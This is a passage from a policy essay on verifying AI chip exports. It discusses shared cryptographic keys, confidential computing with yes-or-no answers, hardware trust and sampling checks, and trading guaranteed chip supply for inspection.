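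A regional agency might be easier to set up. Brazil and Argentina have run one for their nuclear plants since the early 1990s, and Southeast Asian countries could do the same for data centers. But a Southeast Asian agency would not inspect anything in the United States or China, and BIS could ignore its findings. Buyers who remember the American antennas in Iraq might also doubt that either kind of inspector works only for its agency.

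### Keys that no state holds alone

Inspectors would still depend on whoever controls the software in the chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that chips could report their location and need regular permission from the compute provider to keep working. If that provider is American, a foreign buyer would depend on one company and the US government to keep its chips running.

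Cryptographers can divide such power with a threshold scheme. Suppose the United States, Japan, India, Brazil and Malaysia share the key that decrypts location reports, and any three of them must cooperate to use it. Adi Shamir published the basic method in 1979. Let the secret key be 7, and hide it in a formula with two random numbers, here 2 and 3:

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x²

The five countries receive the curve's values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92, and the secret is its value at x = 0. Three points determine the curve, so the first three countries can recover the secret by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two countries cannot, because for any secret they guess, a suitable curve passes through their two points. Real keys are far longer, and the arithmetic is slightly different so that two holders learn nothing about the secret. In some versions each holder does its part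 of the decryption separately, and nobody sees the whole key.

For location checks, each chip could encrypt its identity before replying to a landmark. The landmark's operator would see how quickly the reply came, but three countries would have to work together to identify the chip that sent it.

Different decisions could require different numbers of holders. Aarne and Petrie suggest that all participating states, or a large share of them, should have to sign any change to the rules built into the chips. If chips need an operating license, they suggest that one from any of several major states should be enough. With five holders, this could work as follows:

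| Decision | Holders who must agree | What the United States could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Read a location report | 3 of 5 | Neither read it nor stop the others from reading it |
| Change the chips' rules | 5 of 5 | Block a change but not make one |
| Keep a chip running | 1 of 5 | Keep it running but not switch it off |

The change in the last row would ease the fear of remote shutdown, because a shutdown would require all five countries to withhold their licenses. A system that only checks location needs no license, so it has no off switch.

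Shared control of keys already works elsewhere. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, has protected that system's master key at two sites since 2010. Using the key at either site requires at least three of seven volunteers from around the world. But both sites are in the United States, and no government appears to have tried joint keys for AI chips.

If any three of five countries had to act together to read the reports, US investigations would be slower and less secret. BIS would need two other governments' help to trace a suspected smuggler, and either could warn him. Four of the ten groups of three exclude the United States, so other countries could read reports without it. The arrangement also might not reassure a suspicious buyer such as Brazil, which might notice that the United States, Japan and India could read everything together.

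Joint keys would also be useless if Nvidia could send the chips software that bypassed them. Baker and colleagues say that a chip's seller usually decides which system software the chip will accept, but that it may be possible to give someone else this authority.

### Answers of yes or no

Joint control limits who can read a report, but whoever reads it still learns everything in it. A different proposal is to shorten the report. The main technique is confidential computing, which works roughly like this:

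1. The operator of a data center and the inspector agree on a program that both have examined.
2. The operator encrypts its records so that only this program, on particular hardware, can open them.
3. The hardware runs the program and blocks any other access to the records.
4. It signs the result, which can be a single "yes" or "no", to confirm which program produced it.

Under the November rule, such a program could add up the computing power rented to companies from embargoed countries and report only whether the total exceeded 12 million TPP. US officials would not see customers' names. This would answer most of the objection about surveillance, although the United States would still set the limit.

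Parts of the technique exist. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the organization OpenMined to test AI models confidentially. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes two start-ups with related products. Lucid Computing is building software that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a chip is running a specific model or training one. Amodo Design checks that a data center is running an approved model by repeating parts of a job and comparing the results. Neither method can find a hidden data center, and both need the operator's cooperation.

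Such a program can add up only the records it receives. If a Shanghai company rents chips through a front company in Dubai and the operator believes its customer is Emirati, the program will give the wrong answer. Enough short answers can also reveal a lot. Ten yes-or-no questions can identify any number from 1 to 1,000, and twenty any number up to a million. The parties would therefore have to agree on which questions inspectors could ask and how often.

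BIS would lose the details it uses to investigate. A "no" might have revealed that Megaspeed had chips missing, but not which 50,000. The agreement could allow a full inspection after a "no", which would bring back some of the intrusion. War on the Rocks describes this as a general tradeoff, because more assurance exposes more secrets.

### Trusting hardware that the other side made

Joint keys and short answers both depend on the hardware doing what its designer claims. Assuring both sides that it does is the hardest technical problem, because the buyer fears that the maker has hidden something in the chip and the United States fears that the buyer will tamper with it.

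The usual proposal is to publish the design of the security features and let experts from several countries examine it. Open designs for security chips already exist, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, which Nvidia helped found. Aarne and Petrie expect unhurried public review to produce safer designs than companies rushing to sell chips would. But they warn that a subtle weakness could survive review, and mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. They propose that designers justify every choice to foreign experts or, if that is not enough, develop a new design with them.

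The chip in the server must also match the published design. Britain had a similar problem with Huawei. From 2010, a center in Banbury examined the company's equipment and source code for British networks. In 2018, the center's oversight board could give only limited assurance, partly because the center's experts could not confirm that the networks were running the code the experts had read.

Chips are harder to check than code. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a manufacturer could weaken a security circuit by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which leaves their visible layout the same. Other researchers later detected such changes with an electron microscope. Nobody could examine every chip so closely, so Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If *p* is the share of devices tested and *n* the number that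 someone has tampered with, the chance of testing at least one of those is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Testing would have a 63% chance of catching at least one bad device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100. Both figures assume that the testers would recognize the fault. An intelligence agency interested in one ministry might need very few bad devices, so the body would assign devices to customers at random to keep the agency from knowing where the bad ones would end up.

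Rivals who could not agree on one design might each supply a security processor. Every result would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs did not match. An American backdoor would be useless without a matching Chinese one, and a third country such as Malaysia could trust the pair unless it thought the two countries were colluding. Aarne and Petrie do not work out how to connect the two processors. Both sides would also have to trust the casing around the processors, and the proposed solution is to nest several casings, each designed and made by a different bloc. Either country could also lock the device by making its own processor give a different output, so the design would do little to reassure a buyer who fears remote shutdown.

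Baker and colleagues consider keeping the monitoring outside the AI chip. Simple devices could record samples of the data passing between chips or measure their power use. All parties would use the same open design and take some devices apart to check them. The devices could be added to chips already in use, although the strongest versions need new hardware around the chips. Researchers also do not yet know how to interpret all the readings. The AI chip would still be American, so a cautious operator would also have to restrict what the chip could send out of the building.

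The American worry about tampering is just as serious, because the operator has the chips in its own building. In October 2025 researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract keys that protect confidential computing on Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, they could also fake the proof that an Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing insecure chips at $120 billion for 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data center chips Nvidia shipped in 2023. They conclude that determined states could probably get around the technical checks until research makes substantial progress.

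The US and China could do some of that research jointly. On 24 November 2026, five days after the new BIS rule took effect, Shih, Song and colleagues published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. The group, which includes Chinese and Western researchers, acknowledges that some of the methods are much less mature than others.

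In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also recommend that the United States speed up work on technology for verifying agreements between "mutually distrustful parties". But they want it to extend its lead over China too, partly for leverage in negotiations. A Chinese official who read both recommendations might conclude that the verification was meant to protect that lead.

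### Guaranteed chips in return for inspection

BIS could refuse the next shipment even if monitoring were perfect. Singapore's experience shows that cooperation does not guarantee supply. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that Singapore, India and seven other countries joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including against smuggling. The State Department announced the declaration on 15 November, and the next day BIS announced the rule that put Singapore on its list of five.

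Several researchers have suggested offering countries access in return for accepting rules, as Article IV of the NPT does for nuclear energy. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own AI, share its benefits widely and keep export controls on countries that do not join. Baker and colleagues argue that if inspectors could verify how exported chips are used, the United States might not need to ban exports to whole countries, and American companies could sell more.

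*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers could sell chips with limited networking to countries they would not sell normal chips to. The limited chips would be harder to combine for a large training run. Suppliers would still restrict the best chips, so this would not meet China's demand for equal rights.

Aarne and Petrie discuss sharing finished AI models instead. A country could run a foreign model privately on its own protected chips, and the developer could not take the model back. The country would keep access to that model but would have no right to the next one.

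A real guarantee would have to bind BIS. For example, if a country had passed its inspections, BIS might have to approve its orders within 60 days, up to a total of 50,000 H100s a year. There is a small nuclear precedent in Kazakhstan, where the IAEA has kept 90 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium since 2019 for members whose normal supply fails, provided they comply with safeguards. A store of chips would be less useful, because chips go out of date within a few years.

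The main reply is that guaranteed access would undo the controls. Operators answer questions about their customers largely because they want more chips. Once the chips arrive, the United States cannot easily get them back, and a country could build up a large stock before expelling inspectors, as North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002. A guarantee could also force American customers to wait during a shortage, which the January 2026 policy on China was written to prevent.

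As long as Washington wants to keep China's computing power below its own, it cannot guarantee China a supply of the best chips, whatever inspections China accepts.

The reply is much weaker for Brazil or Malaysia, where BIS says it worries about diversion and Chinese use. If inspectors could rule out both, BIS would have no stated reason to refuse. The guarantee could lapse after a failed inspection, so operators would still have to answer questions, and an annual limit would slow any stockpiling. The United States would mainly lose the freedom to refuse chips for other reasons, such as a trade dispute. In Brazil's case, Juliana Antonelli objects to a foreign power having this freedom, and better inspections alone would not remove it.
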